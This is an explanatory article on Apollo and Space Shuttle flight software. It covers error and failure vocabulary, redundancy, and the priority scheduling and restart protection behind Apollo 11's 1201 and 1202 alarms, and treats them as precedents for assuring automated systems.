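# Apollo guidance and Space Shuttle flight software as precedents for high-assurance automation

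## The two flight computers and what high assurance means

The Apollo Guidance Computer and the Space Shuttle's flight computers ran early software on which crews' lives depended from second to second. On July 20, 1969, the computer in the Apollo 11 lunar module raised five overload alarms during the descent to the Moon. Its software restarted after each one and kept flying the spacecraft, and Neil Armstrong landed. The Shuttle flew 135 missions between April 1981 and July 2011 with a separate backup program on board in case the primary software failed. No crew ever pressed the button to engage it, which the astronaut Mike Mullane, writing in Amazing Stories (2015), credited to the IBM team behind the primary software. Two of the flights, Challenger's in 1986 and Columbia's in 2003, killed their crews, but software caused neither accident.

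### Apollo: one computer in each spacecraft

The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, which had specialized in guidance by gyroscopes and accelerometers since 1939, designed the Apollo computer and wrote its programs. Each landing mission carried two identical computers, one in the command module, which stayed in lunar orbit, and one in the lunar module. Each computer measured about six inches by one foot by two feet, weighed 70 pounds and drew about 55 watts. It contained 5,600 copies of a single logic gate, two to a chip. Eldon Hall, the principal designer, took a risk in using integrated circuits, which were still immature in the early 1960s.

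Programmers had 36K words of fixed memory (a K is 1,024) and 2K words of erasable memory, with each word holding 15 bits of data and one check bit. The fixed memory looked like a rope of woven copper wire, and nobody could change its contents in flight. Everything that varied, such as position, velocity and intermediate results, had to fit in the erasable memory, which different parts of the program used in turn. The computers of both spacecraft together held 152 kilobytes.

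On the Apollo computer, a memory cycle took 11.7 microseconds and an addition took two cycles. For the vector and matrix arithmetic of navigation, programmers used a compact but slow interpreted language. A cross product in it took about 5 milliseconds, so the computer could have done about 200 per second if it did nothing else.

The crew operated the computer through a display and keyboard with 19 keys and three five-digit number registers. Commands were pairs of numbers, a "verb" for the action and a "noun" for the thing acted on. Verb 16 Noun 68, for example, continuously displayed values including the difference between the altitude the landing radar measured and the altitude the computer had calculated. The panel also showed program alarms, numbered warnings that appeared when the software detected an abnormal condition.

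If the lunar module's main computer failed during the landing, the crew could not switch to a second copy. Their backup was the abort guidance system, a smaller machine with 6,144 words of memory, made by a different company, TRW. *Computers in Spaceflight* (Tomayko, 1988) does not count this as true redundancy, because the smaller machine could safely abort a mission but could not complete one.

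### The Shuttle: five computers and no other way to fly

The Shuttle depended on its computers far more heavily than Apollo did. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), a review requested by NASA, describes an unstable vehicle that cannot fly during ascent or descent without active control from a pilot or an automatic system. Even a pilot had to act through the computers, and could not fly the orbiter if all of them failed. No cables or rods connected the control stick to the control surfaces. The stick sent electrical signals to the computers, which sent commands to the hydraulics.

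NASA installed five identical IBM AP-101 computers, a model related to machines already used in military aircraft. Tomayko gives an average speed of 480,000 instructions a second and, by the first flight, a memory of 104K words of 32 bits. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, had estimated 32K words in its bid, and NASA doubled the figure to be safe. The software then grew past 700K, too large to fit in memory, so the crew had to load the programs for ascent, orbit and descent from magnetic tape as the mission went on. A later version of the computer, which the whole fleet had by 1991, held 256,000 words and ran up to three times as fast.

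During ascent and descent, four of the five computers ran the same program, the Primary Avionics Software System (PASS), which IBM wrote. The National Research Council put it at about 400,000 lines of code in more than 1,500 separately compiled units. The fifth computer ran the Backup Flight System (BFS), about 90,000 lines that Rockwell wrote separately. The BFS contained little beyond the functions the crew needed to finish an ascent or a return to Earth and to control the vehicle in orbit.

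The laboratory and its suppliers made the hardware of Apollo's single computer reliable through expensive quality control. For the Shuttle, NASA instead bought a more ordinary computer and relied on carrying several.

### The basic vocabulary

An *error* is a mistake in the software itself, whether or not anyone ever sees its effects. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) describes one that flew from the first Shuttle mission until the loss of Challenger. A variable that recorded how many main engines had been running started at 0 instead of 3. The mistake mattered only if an engine failed within 40 milliseconds after the solid rocket boosters lit. In that case the software would have skipped raising the power of the two remaining engines, and the vehicle might have followed a path that overstressed or overheated it. No engine failed in that window. A contractor's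 engineer found the mistake in April 1988 by reading the code. Until then it was a *latent error*, which is an undiscovered error in released software.

A *failure* occurs when the system stops doing what it must. In September 1981, the crew of the second Shuttle mission was practicing an emergency landing in Spain in a simulator when all the primary computers locked up. The cause was a software error that had also been present on the first mission in April, where it did no harm because the events needed to trigger it did not occur. All three main engines had to fail, and the software had to detect the third failure between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second. An error is a property of the code, but the chance of failure also depends on what happens while the code is running.

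*Real-time software* must deliver its results by a deadline, and a correct command that arrives too late is as bad as a wrong one. Andrew Klausman, a manager of the Shuttle's backup software, said in SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross* that 120 milliseconds without control could lose the vehicle during parts of the flight. The primary software ran its most urgent functions, including flight control, 25 times a second, so 120 milliseconds was the length of three passes.

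*Fault tolerance* is the ability to keep doing the essential job after something goes wrong. The Shuttle's hardware demonstrated this early, in 1977, when NASA released the test orbiter Enterprise from the back of a Boeing 747 for its first approach and landing test. One of the computers failed at the moment of release, but Enterprise still landed successfully.

Two mechanisms made this possible. First, whenever a computer accepted an input, delivered an output or moved to a new process, it sent a three-bit code to the others and waited up to 4 milliseconds for theirs. If a code came late or did not match, the other computers ignored the computer that sent it from then on. Second, each actuator, a hydraulic device that moved a control surface, took commands from all four computers, and three matching commands physically overpowered a fourth that differed. Only the crew could cut the power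 to a failed computer, because with an automatic shutdown, a software error common to all four could have turned them all off.

That last precaution shows the limit of redundancy. Tomayko reports projections that computer failure would destroy a computer-controlled aircraft on three in a million flights with three computers and four in a billion with four. A gain of that size is believable for machines that break down independently, but it doesn't apply to a mistake in the program, because all four copies contain the same mistake and will reach it together. Johnson explains in *Space Shuttle General Purpose Computer (GPC) Case Study* that the fifth computer carried different software from a different company for this reason.

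*Verification* checks that software meets its requirements, and *validation* checks that the requirements are the right ones. A mistake from 1982 shows what verification is for. The Shuttle software was supposed to end a propellant dump during an emergency descent once the vehicle's acceleration passed 0.05 g. Programmers changed this limit from a fixed number to one they could set for each mission, but the new value was entered as 1.61, which is the same limit in feet per second squared, when the software expected multiples of g. IBM inspected the code but released the change without testing it. Crew training in the simulator exposed the problem, a laboratory test followed the next day, and the wrong value was never used in flight.

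Apollo 5, the uncrewed first flight of the lunar module, illustrates why validation matters. Its computer had a routine that waited a set time after ignition, checked the thrust and shut the engine down if the thrust was too low. Shortly before the launch in January 1968, the people preparing the flight began to suspect a leaky fuel valve, and they decided to arm the engine at the moment of ignition instead of several seconds earlier. The propellant now had further to travel, so the thrust built up late. Nobody told the programmers, who could easily have lengthened the wait. The routine shut the engine down, and mission control had to achieve the main objectives of the flight from the ground. Checking the code against its specification would not have revealed the problem, because the code met the specification but the specification no longer fitted the engine.

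*Assurance* is justified confidence, backed by evidence open to inspection, that a system will do what it must and not do what it must not. Before each Shuttle flight, software managers signed a Certificate of Flight Readiness, and assurance entitled them to sign it. Inspectable evidence is a separate requirement from quality, because software can be very good while outsiders have no adequate way to confirm it. The National Research Council found the Shuttle software to be "in the main, excellent", but it also found that much of the knowledge of how the work was done passed from person to person and appeared in no document.

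### Few errors, survived errors and prior evidence

"The software worked" can mean that the software had few errors, that the system survived the errors and faults that occurred, or that there was good evidence beforehand that it would work. Each of these claims can be true without the others, and Apollo and the Shuttle support them to different degrees.

The Shuttle software owes its reputation mostly to having few errors. Jenkins, in *Advanced Vehicle Automation and Computers Aboard the Shuttle*, repeats a judgment from after the Challenger accident that the primary software was for all practical purposes error-free. A column in Communications of the ACM, by a contributor to a book on the Shuttle's legacy, calls the achievement remarkable but rejects "bug free" and "zero defects" as untrue. The column is right about those labels, because according to Orr, who had tested the software before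 the first flight, the version in use when Challenger was lost still contained more than 300 errors that engineers found over the next 25 years. That may be a small number for a program of 400,000 lines.

The case that Apollo's software had few errors is weaker. Engineers began to understand only after the second landing that a wrong figure for how fast the descent engine responded had left the routine controlling its throttle close to unstable. The thrust had swung by about 25 percent from peak to peak in the final phases of both landings.

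Apollo has the stronger evidence on surviving faults, though. Apollo 11's computer was overloaded in flight, and the landing continued. An electrical mismatch in a radar interface caused the overload, so the system survived a fault from outside the program. The Shuttle's hardware passed a comparable test with Enterprise, but its protection against software errors was never tested in flight because no flight needed it. The 135 missions flown without a switch to the backup are evidence about the primary software, but they don't show whether the backup would have worked in flight. The best evidence that it would have is the 1981 simulator session, in which the crew engaged the backup and it took over.

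Prior evidence is the hardest of the three to judge, since it is easy to credit people with knowledge they gained only later. The managers who approved the first launch in 1981 did not have the record of 135 missions that we have now. Nor did they have the "error-free" verdict, which came after 25 flights and tens of thousands of hours of ground testing. They could not test the software exhaustively. Jenkins cites an estimate that testing every possible branch in the primary software would take 10,000 years. The managers had a record of inspections and selected tests, and a backup in case these had missed something.

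The Apollo engineers had some evidence of their own that a flight could survive a restart. In Cambridge they had pressed a restart button at random moments during simulated flights, and once the restart protection was working, the program carried on each time. Although nobody expected an overload on that landing, a review before the mission had classed the overload alarm as one the crew could fly through if it did not come too often.

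Anyone who has to approve a new system must rely on evidence gathered before its first flight, because it has no flight record yet. This is also why the two precedents are relevant to systems that contain learned components. A learned component gets its behavior from training on data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. An example is a neural network that has learned from thousands of labeled photographs to find a runway in a camera image.

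Such a network has no line of code where an engineer could find a 0 that should be a 3. Whether the Apollo and Shuttle methods can still help there depends on what produced each record, what that work cost, and how much of it relied on people being able to read the program.

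## Priority scheduling and the Apollo 11 overload

During a landing, the lunar module's computer had to track the spacecraft's position, steer, control the throttle, read the landing radar and respond to the crew's keystrokes. It had one processor, so it could do only one task at a time. In the mid-1960s, Hal Laning of the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory designed the system that divided the processor's time among these tasks, with no earlier example to follow. That system raised the five alarms on Apollo 11.

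### Jobs, tasks and memory

Laning divided the work into jobs and tasks. A *job* could be of any length and carried a priority number. A program called the Executive ran the waiting job with the highest number. If a more urgent job arrived, the Executive suspended the current one at a convenient point and returned to it later. A *task* was a very short piece of code that had to start at a particular time. A second program, the Waitlist, started each task by interrupting whatever job was running.

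The Executive and the Waitlist often worked together. Every two seconds during the descent, a task read the accelerometers, which counted changes in velocity. It then scheduled a long job, SERVICER, through the Executive and put itself back on the Waitlist to run again two seconds later. SERVICER updated the position and velocity, calculated the acceleration the spacecraft needed, sent commands to the throttle and the autopilot, and refreshed the crew's display.

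The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969) gives the job priorities for the landing. George Cherry, the director of the landing software project, sent it to NASA as a letter two weeks after the flight. Reading the landing radar had priority 32, handling a keystroke 30 and correcting the gyroscopes 21. SERVICER, the job that guided the spacecraft, was at the bottom of the list, with priority 20 for most of its run, because it was by far the longest job. A radar job ran for about a millisecond, slept while the radar took its reading, and then ran for another millisecond, so letting it go first hardly delayed SERVICER. Priority reflected how urgently a job needed the processor rather than how much the mission depended on it.

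A suspended job needed somewhere to keep its intermediate results. The Executive gave every job a *core set*, 12 words of erasable memory. Jobs that did vector and matrix arithmetic also got a *vector accumulator area*, or VAC area, of 43 words. There were eight core sets and five VAC areas, so at most eight jobs could be in progress, and at most five of those could use vectors. A job held its memory until it finished, even while asleep or suspended. As long as jobs finished as fast as new ones arrived, memory use stayed roughly steady.

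### The alternative of fixed time slots

The obvious alternative to priority scheduling was a timetable. Programmers would cut the work into pieces and give each piece a fixed slot in a repeating cycle. Don Eyles, who programmed the lunar descent, calls this a "boxcar" design in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (2004). He objects that programmers may have to redo the timetable whenever any piece of the software changes, and that the system fails as soon as one function takes longer than its slot.

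Suppose each fixed time slot lasts 0.100 seconds and the guidance calculation normally takes 0.090. If the processor loses 13 percent of its time to something else, the calculation takes 0.103 seconds and overruns its slot. Other slots may have plenty of spare time, but guidance cannot use it. Laning's design pooled all the spare time so that any job could use it when needed.

Priority scheduling made the system less predictable, since nobody could work out in advance exactly which job would be running when. Eyles argues that engineers could still understand and verify the system well enough, and that it was more reliable on the whole. Martin (1994), in *Apollo 11*, goes further, saying that a scheme demanding time for every scheduled task would have lost the flight. Fred Martin was a deputy director in the laboratory's software work, so both men were defending their own system. Nobody flew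 the alternative, and a timetable with enough slack in every slot would have absorbed the same loss of time, though a computer this slow had little time to spare for slack. Martin adds that Apollo 11 led engineers at NASA and at his later company to fight for a priority scheduler on the Shuttle, which eventually used both designs.

### Two power supplies out of step

The extra load on Apollo 11 came from the rendezvous radar, which the crew needed to find the command module after leaving the Moon. Its mode switch had three positions. In LGC (lunar module guidance computer), the computer controlled the radar. In AUTO, the radar tracked its target without the computer. In SLEW, the antenna stayed still unless the crew steered it by hand. The computer did not need the antenna's angles in AUTO or SLEW, but it still received them.

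The antenna turned about two axes, the shaft and the trunnion. On each axis, a sensor called a resolver received an alternating voltage of 800 cycles a second and produced signals that depended on the angle. An electronic unit compared these signals with a reference voltage of the same frequency and sent the computer a pulse for every small change in angle. The comparison worked only if the two voltages rose and fell together.

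With the switch in AUTO or SLEW, the resolvers drew their voltage from a control assembly supplied by Grumman, the builder of the lunar module, while the reference voltage came from the guidance system. An interface control document, which specifies how equipment from different makers must fit together, required the two supplies to be "frequency locked" but not in phase, so their cycles could be offset. The offset stayed constant once the equipment was running, but its size was a matter of chance. It depended on when the computer, which the crew always powered up second, began sending its synchronizing signal.

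The worst offsets were near a quarter or three quarters of a cycle, and Apollo 11 evidently had one of these. At these offsets the resolver signals matched no possible angle, so the electronic units kept counting up and down, at up to 6,400 pulses a second on each axis, while the antenna stood still. This happened whether or not the radar had power.

Every pulse made the computer add to or subtract from a counter, which took one memory cycle. These updates were not jobs, so the Executive could not give them a low priority or postpone them, and they slowed every program.

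Engineers had already found and documented the fault during launch-site tests of LM-3, the lunar module that flew on Apollo 9, but nobody corrected it. George Silver, a guidance specialist at the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, remembered those tests when he heard the alarms on television at home. In Eyles's account, Silver reached the laboratory's representatives in Houston less than an hour before the crew were due to leave the Moon. Martin remembers asking Silver during the search whether he had ever seen the computer run slowly, and Silver replying that he had and that he called it "cycle stealing". The accounts differ on how the explanation emerged, but both credit Silver. The laboratory told NASA that some people had known about the radar interface and many others had known how a 15 percent loss of computer time would affect the landing, but that these people "never got together on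 the subject".

### The shortfall in each two-second cycle

At 11.7 microseconds per memory cycle, two counters running at full speed would take

2 × 6,400 × 11.7 microseconds ≈ 0.15 seconds

out of every second, or 15 percent of the computer's time.

This 15 percent loss is an upper limit, because the counting slowed whenever it changed direction. *Simulating the RR-CDU Interface* (Tillman, 1969) describes measurements of the effect at Grumman, where Clint Tillman's colleagues connected a resolver tester to the real electronic units and then ran a simulated landing with the Apollo 11 program. The measured angles swung over a range of about 13 degrees, almost always at full speed, and the reversals reduced the number of pulses by about 15 percent. Reducing the maximum loss by that proportion leaves a loss of about 13 percent. Eyles gives 13.36 percent as the largest loss the Grumman tests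 found, and he considers it the best documented figure for the flight.

The laboratory had prepared for a smaller loss of this kind. Its engineers simulated every known load on the computer, then added an imaginary drain from an unknown source. They adjusted the code and the length of the guidance cycle until the landing programs could tolerate a drain of 10 percent with an extra display running. More margin would have required a longer interval between guidance calculations, or faster code that took up more memory.

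The computer had less spare time as the landing went on. Once the landing radar had detected the surface, the computer had to convert its readings into navigation coordinates. Displaying the altitude difference with Verb 16 Noun 68 used more time. Later, in the visibility phase, when the crew could see the landing site through the window, the code that let them move the target used still more. The table compares the margins Eyles gives with a loss of 13.36 percent, or 0.267 seconds in each two-second cycle.

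| Part of the descent | Spare time | Spare seconds per cycle | Balance after the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, before landing radar data | over 15% | over 0.30 | at least 0.03 left |
| Braking, with landing radar data | about 13% | about 0.26 | about zero |
| Braking, with Verb 16 Noun 68 as well | 10% or less | 0.20 or less | at least 0.07 short |
| Visibility phase | under 10% | under 0.20 | at least 0.07 short |

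With a margin of exactly 10 percent, the programs needed 1.8 seconds of each 2-second cycle. The counters took another 0.267 seconds, so the computer had 2.067 seconds of work every 2 seconds. After the second alarm, Buzz Aldrin remarked from the cockpit that the alarm seemed to come up when the Verb 16 Noun 68 display was on.

### How the memory ran out

SERVICER had the lowest priority, so it ran short of time. It was still running when the two seconds were up, but the task that started it ran on a fixed schedule and requested it again anyway. The Executive treated this as a new job and allocated a new core set and a new VAC area, while the old copy still occupied its own. If the new copy didn't finish either, the next request took a third core set and a third VAC area, and so on until none were left.

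The alarm number showed the crew which kind of memory had run out. Alarm 1202 meant that no core set was free, and alarm 1201 meant that no VAC area was free. The laboratory worked out by elimination that duplicate jobs must be responsible, because one copy of each job could never have filled the memory. Only eight kinds of job could run during the landing, only three of those used a VAC area, and some could not run at the same time as others.

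Tillman got more direct evidence by changing the data sent down by the simulated spacecraft to include the job the Executive was trying to start at each alarm. In all seven alarms during the run, that job was an ordinary one from the laboratory's list. He warned that such a job might not have caused the overload, since the Executive raised the alarm on whichever request came next after the memory was full.

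He could also explain why both 1201 and 1202 alarms appeared. The job that refreshed the display needed a VAC area only when the display was flashing. The display flashed at the start of the visibility phase to invite the crew to enable the controls for moving the landing site. The flight's single 1201 alarm came before they did so. The other four alarms were 1202s, which occurred when the display job needed only a core set.

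The laboratory considered having the Executive make room by discarding the waiting job with the lowest priority. It rejected this because a low-priority job, such as SERVICER, could still be crucial, and it did not want the scheduler to make choices that could affect the mission. Instead, the Executive raised the alarm and forced a restart, which cleared away the unfinished copies. The job the scheduler starved was navigation and guidance, and the restart separated essential work from the rest. Martin therefore gives the scheduler too much credit in describing the jobs that lost out as the ones of lowest priority, "perhaps a display refresh or some other non-essential procedure".

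### Where the arithmetic stops predicting the alarms

The laboratory timed the alarms at 316, 356, 552, 578 and 594 seconds after the engine lit. Aldrin had called up the Verb 16 Noun 68 display at 304 seconds and again at 346, so the first two alarms came about 12 and 10 seconds after he called it up.

A shortfall of 0.067 seconds per cycle looks too small to do this so quickly. If the computer had always finished each copy of SERVICER before starting the next, the delay would have reached two seconds after 30 cycles, or a minute, and filling five VAC areas would have taken several minutes. The timing makes more sense if new copies ran while old ones waited, which fits Eyles's description of unfinished "stubs" piling up. One stub per cycle would have filled the five VAC areas in 10 seconds and left only three core sets for all other jobs.

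But this simple model does not fit the rest of the descent. The visibility phase began at 506 seconds with a shortfall at least as large as before, yet its first alarm came 46 seconds later. The next two followed after 26 and 16 seconds. The laboratory's log also shows that Aldrin requested the display a third time, at 374 seconds, and that no alarm followed for almost three minutes. That display may have been brief, because the log shows "Key Release" six seconds after the request.

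The Grumman simulation did not match the flight's timing either. The first time the pilot called up the display, it ran for more than 12 seconds without an alarm. A 1202 alarm also occurred about 64 seconds into the final phase, when the pilot controlled the rate of descent with a switch. Armstrong spent 2 minutes and 20 seconds in that phase without one. Tillman had not tried to copy the trajectory exactly, and he still judged the agreement with the flight good enough to confirm the diagnosis.

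Averages over two seconds show that the computer could not keep up with its work, but they leave out too much detail to predict when an alarm would occur. The job that measured the landing radar's altitude could hold a core set for up to 0.1 seconds while it slept, and the one that measured velocity held its core set for about half a second. Keystrokes started short jobs at unpredictable times, and the radar counters slowed whenever they reversed. An alarm occurred when enough of these overlapped with unfinished copies of SERVICER. Predicting when the memory would fill requires simulating the individual jobs, and even then the prediction is only rough.

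### Competing explanations

The most common explanation of the alarms is a mistake in the crew's checklist, and Eyles once gave it too. The checklist did tell the crew to put the radar switch in AUTO just before the landing program began. Martin found the instruction in the procedures book that night. He wondered why the problem had never come up in training, and later learned that the switch in the trainer was not connected to a real computer.

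Eyles now rejects the explanation because the switch was in a permitted position that should have been harmless. In his view the error was in the interface document, which left out the phase. He compares the case with the engine shutdown on Apollo 5, which the public wrongly blamed on the computer. He is right about the cause, since the crew followed the checklist and it included only steps that the equipment was supposed to allow. But a different checklist would have avoided the alarms, and the laboratory told NASA that hardware engineers could have prevented them by examining the crew's checklist. Those engineers would have needed to remember the fault from the LM-3 tests.

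Accounts also differ on why the radar was on. According to Discover's *Apollo 11's "1202 Alarm" Explained*, the crew turned it on to track the command module as a safety measure. Eyles thinks it was on only so that it would be warmed up in case of an abort, with the switch in AUTO or SLEW to keep the antenna from moving needlessly. The disagreement matters less because the counters would have run even with the radar switched off.

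Documents from 1969 contradict a third explanation, that the computer was trying to process radar data. Adler (1998), in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms*, recalls that the wrong switch settings caused the Executive to schedule repeated rendezvous radar jobs, which filled the core sets. His memory deserves some weight because he wrote the lunar module's other powered-flight programs alongside Eyles. But the laboratory's list of landing jobs includes no rendezvous radar job, and neither do the seven jobs that Tillman recorded. Adler also remembers seven core sets, but that was the number in the command module's program. Martin's similar statement that the computer was "looking for" radar data may come partly from the switch labels. The position marked AUTO on Apollo 11 had earlier been marked MANUAL, and AUTO had been the old name for the position in which the computer controlled the radar.

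### Removing the fault and the fixed cycle

The crew fixed the immediate problem by moving the switch to LGC before they left the Moon. NASA changed the checklist for later landings, and the laboratory added a check to the next version of the program. If the switch was in any position other than LGC, the computer held the radar's electronic units at zero, which stopped the pulses.

These changes dealt with one source of lost time. Another could still have overloaded the computer, because the program started SERVICER, its most important job, every two seconds whether or not the previous copy had finished. Eyles and Adler proposed that each SERVICER should start the next when it ended. An overloaded computer would then run its guidance cycle a little less often, and copies could not pile up. However, engineers would have to show that the spacecraft remained stable when the cycle length varied.

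The laboratory had proposed a similar change in November 1968, but it was rejected on January 21, 1969, six months before the landing. After Apollo 11, the programmers built a working version and showed that it could withstand very large losses of time. By then NASA had decided that Apollo 17 would be the last landing. With so few flights left, the board that controlled the software did not want major changes to the landing programs, so the variable cycle never flew.

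## Restart protection and the decision to continue the landing

About a year before Apollo 11, the MIT programmers received a new requirement that the crew be able to turn the computer off and on again without interrupting a landing or any other vital maneuver. The requirement came from concern about hardware problems, such as a brief loss of power. The programmers met it with *restart protection*, which records safe points in a computation so that it can resume correctly after the computer restarts. On Apollo 11, the software used this protection five times to recover from an overload.

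### Resuming a calculation halfway through

Eyles calls the safe points waypoints and explains them with a program that adds 1 to a number X:

```
NEW_X = X + 1
(record a waypoint here)
X = NEW_X
```

Suppose X is 5 and there is no waypoint between the two steps. The program sets NEW_X to 6 and copies it into X. If the computer then restarts and goes back to the first line, the program reads 6 from X, adds 1 again and ends with 7. If X were the spacecraft's velocity, the computer would have counted the same push from the engine twice.

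Once the program has recorded the waypoint, a restart takes it back only to the copying step, and copying 6 into X again still leaves 6. If the restart comes before the waypoint is recorded, X is still 5, so repeating the addition gives 6 again. The method works because neither step overwrites the number it starts from. A single step that added 1 directly to X would be unsafe, because after a restart the program would have no way to determine whether the addition had already happened.

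The flight software had waypoints at the start of blocks of code, and the programs recorded their progress in *phase tables*. A restart emptied the queues of both the Executive and the Waitlist, then used the phase tables to restart the essential work. If several copies of a job were waiting, only the newest was restarted. Anything without an entry in the tables was lost, including displays that the crew had called up to monitor the flight, though they could call them up again. The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory described this to NASA as a "two-edged sword", because a programmer might forget to make an entry for something crucial.

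A power failure, an apparent endless loop, or a word of fixed memory that failed its check could cause a restart. The software could also force one by calling a routine named BAILOUT when it had no way to continue. The Executive did this when it ran out of core sets or VAC areas.

The programmers pressed the restart button at random on a simulator with a real Apollo computer and realistic cockpits. Random presses are a good test of waypoints, since a real restart could come at any instruction, but a weaker test of restarts on a computer that is already short of time and has old jobs waiting. Tillman tested that case at Grumman after the flight. The pilot noticed no disturbance from the restarts, and the landing seemed normal, although Tillman had not yet reviewed the trajectory data.

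### Five alarms in two phases

The first alarm, a 1202, came at about 34,000 feet, while Aldrin was displaying the altitude comparison (Verb 16 Noun 68). The restart discarded the unfinished copies of SERVICER, the navigation and guidance job. It also discarded Aldrin's display, which had no entry in the phase tables, so the panel returned to the normal descent display. Aldrin called up the comparison again, and a second 1202 followed with the same result.

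In the braking phase, each restart cleared the backlog and the extra work that had pushed the computer into overload. Houston offered to monitor the altitude difference from the ground, which removed that work from the computer.

When the visibility phase began at 7,400 feet, the extra code for moving the landing site became part of the essential work, so a restart could not drop it. A 1201 alarm and then two 1202s came within 42 seconds. Each restart cleared the backlog, but the same work resumed and created a new one.

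Nine seconds after the last alarm, at about 650 feet, Armstrong switched the autopilot from automatic to Attitude Hold, which let him tilt the spacecraft with a hand controller and held its attitude when he let go. Twelve seconds later, at about 430 feet, he entered the final phase. The computer still controlled the thrust to keep a steady rate of descent, which he could change by one foot per second with each flick of a switch. These two changes reduced the computer's work enough to prevent further alarms.

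Armstrong made the change to fly past a crater surrounded by boulders, and it also happened to reduce the computer's load. He had also tried Attitude Hold briefly 22 seconds into the visibility phase to check his controls. That test may partly explain why the first alarm of that phase came so late.

### The failed rehearsal and the list of codes

Houston had already mishandled an alarm like this in a simulation on July 5, eleven days before launch. Richard Koos, a simulation supervisor, put the flight controllers through a landing with a deliberate 1201 alarm. Jack Garman, a young NASA computer specialist, had helped to devise the test, according to *Jack Garman, NASA Engineer Who 'Saved' Apollo 11 from Alarms*. The astronauts Dave Scott and Jim Irwin flew the simulator. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, did not recognize the code and called an abort.

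The abort was unnecessary. According to Hersch's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)*, Koos rebuked Bales and the flight director, Gene Kranz, and gave the team four more hours of training on program alarms the next day. Bales told The Sunday Post he remembered an argument afterwards about whether the landing should have continued. He gave the alarm code as 1210, but the other accounts agree on 1201.

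Kranz told the team to work out a response to every alarm, and Bales's group went through the codes with experts from MIT. In a magazine article reposted on Airline Pilot Forums, Bales says there were about 40 alarms, about 10 of which required judgment. Garman wrote out a list by hand. According to *Apollo 11's Momentous Landing Came Down to One Tough Call*, Bales put his copy under the glass of his console, and Garman kept his in front of him.

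The review classed the 1202 alarm as "go" unless it came too often or the trajectory deviated. The controllers could apply this rule without knowing why the computer was overloaded, because they could see the spacecraft's path and the frequency of the alarms on their screens. But the versions of the rule that Eyles and Garman give set no number for "too often", so someone had to judge whether three alarms in 42 seconds was too many.

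The preparation did not reach Aldrin, the crew member responsible for the computer. He recalled in NASA's *Apollo 11 Lunar Surface Journal* that nobody had told him which alarms were "go", and he called this a flaw in communications.

### The half minute before the first answer

In the journal's transcript, 27 seconds pass between Armstrong's first report of an alarm and Houston's "We're Go on that alarm". Aldrin had to enter a command to read the code. Sixteen seconds after the first report, Armstrong asked with some urgency for an explanation. In a back room, Garman said "go". Beside him, Russ Larson of MIT gave a thumbs-up, and later admitted he had been too scared to speak. Bales passed the answer to Kranz, and Charlie Duke radioed it to the crew.

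The computer had already restarted and resumed guidance before anyone had decided whether the crew should abandon the landing. During the same half minute, Houston approved the landing radar's readings, and Aldrin entered the command that allowed the computer to use them.

The best early check on the trajectory came about 30 seconds after the second alarm. Houston had told the crew that the engine would reduce thrust 6 minutes and 25 seconds after ignition, and it did. This was good evidence that the guidance program was still calculating properly, but it did little to show that the computer's position estimate was correct. Armstrong pointed out afterwards that the spacecraft was heading about three miles too far downrange, and that a computer with the right position would have reduced thrust later.

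When the 1201 alarm came, the controllers needed only a few seconds to recognize it as the same type and repeat the "go". It is harder to say how much the failed rehearsal helped. NASA credits Garman's preparation with preventing an abort. Kranz was less sure in an interview with Clash (2012). He thought the team would have pressed on even if Bales had not known the alarm, though he could not say for how long, because controllers are more cautious in training than in a mission on which the whole program depends. Armstrong similarly said after the flight that crews in simulations were "spring-loaded" to abort, while he and Aldrin had been spring-loaded to land.

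If Kranz is right, the list mattered mainly because it gave the controllers a reason for a decision they were already inclined to make. Having a reason was still valuable, because an inclination to continue would have been dangerous if the alarm had been more serious.

The engineers also disagree about how much Garman could have known. Adler says the controllers knew the mission could go on because MIT had tested restarts so thoroughly. Martin remembers that the laboratory itself could not assess the danger in real time, and he calls Garman's decision "gutsy". Both accounts can be true, because the tests had shown what a restart would preserve, but nobody yet knew what was taking up the computer's time or whether it would take more.

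### What the alarms cost Armstrong

While the computer flew the descent, Armstrong was supposed to spend the visibility phase studying the landing site. The computer displayed an angle, and he could look through the matching mark on his window's scale to see where it was taking him. He could then move that landing point with his hand controller.

Armstrong told NASA's debriefing that the alarms had drawn his attention inside the cockpit. He had been concerned about whether the crew could continue at all, and they worked on clearing the alarms and "keeping the machine flying". They could not look out at the landing area until they were below 2,000 feet, roughly a minute after the phase began. His heart rate rose from 120 to 150 during this period. By the time he had studied the ground ahead, he judged that he could not stop short of the boulders, so he flew over them.

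The landing burn lasted 36 seconds longer than planned, and the journal attributes nearly all of this to the flight past the boulders. The alarms alone do not explain the delay. Paul Fjeld, a contributor to the journal, argues that the window scale was almost useless on this flight because sloshing propellant kept rocking the spacecraft. He adds that the computer's actual target was more than 500 feet from where Armstrong thought it was. An earlier look outside might have given Armstrong more time to choose a landing spot, but he could not have relied on the scale.

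The "go" rule was based on how often the alarm came and what the spacecraft did, but it did not account for the alarm's effect on the pilot.

### Whether the design saved the landing

Martin writes that he and most of his colleagues always thought the system "operated as designed and saved the flight". The record of the braking phase supports him. The computer had more work than it could finish, and twice it returned to normal within moments. The laboratory says its engineers had known that unfinished jobs could pile up and had made the Executive respond with a restart.

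Even so, this success was partly luck. Eyles says restart protection was meant mainly for hardware faults, and that its ability to shed load was a useful by-product. The same design, with its fixed two-second cycle, had created the backlog.

The claim is weaker for the visibility phase. In its letter to NASA, the laboratory distinguished a temporary overload, which a restart could fix, from a permanent one, which it called very dangerous. Between 7,400 feet and Armstrong's change of mode, the overload on Apollo 11 was close to permanent. The restarts kept guidance running but could not end the overload. Luck also played a part in the controllers' decision to continue. The throttle control on the same landing was close to unstable for an unrelated reason, and Eyles thinks that if the thrust had begun to swing wildly, Houston would have linked the swings to the alarms and the crew would have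 had to abort.

Allan Klumpp, who worked at the laboratory and had designed the guidance equations for the landing, raised a further objection. *A Collection of the Known Manifestations of Time Loss in Luminary* (Klumpp, 1970) describes what could happen if the Apollo 13 programs lost far more time than anyone expected. He found that unfinished SERVICER jobs could do harm if they finished late.

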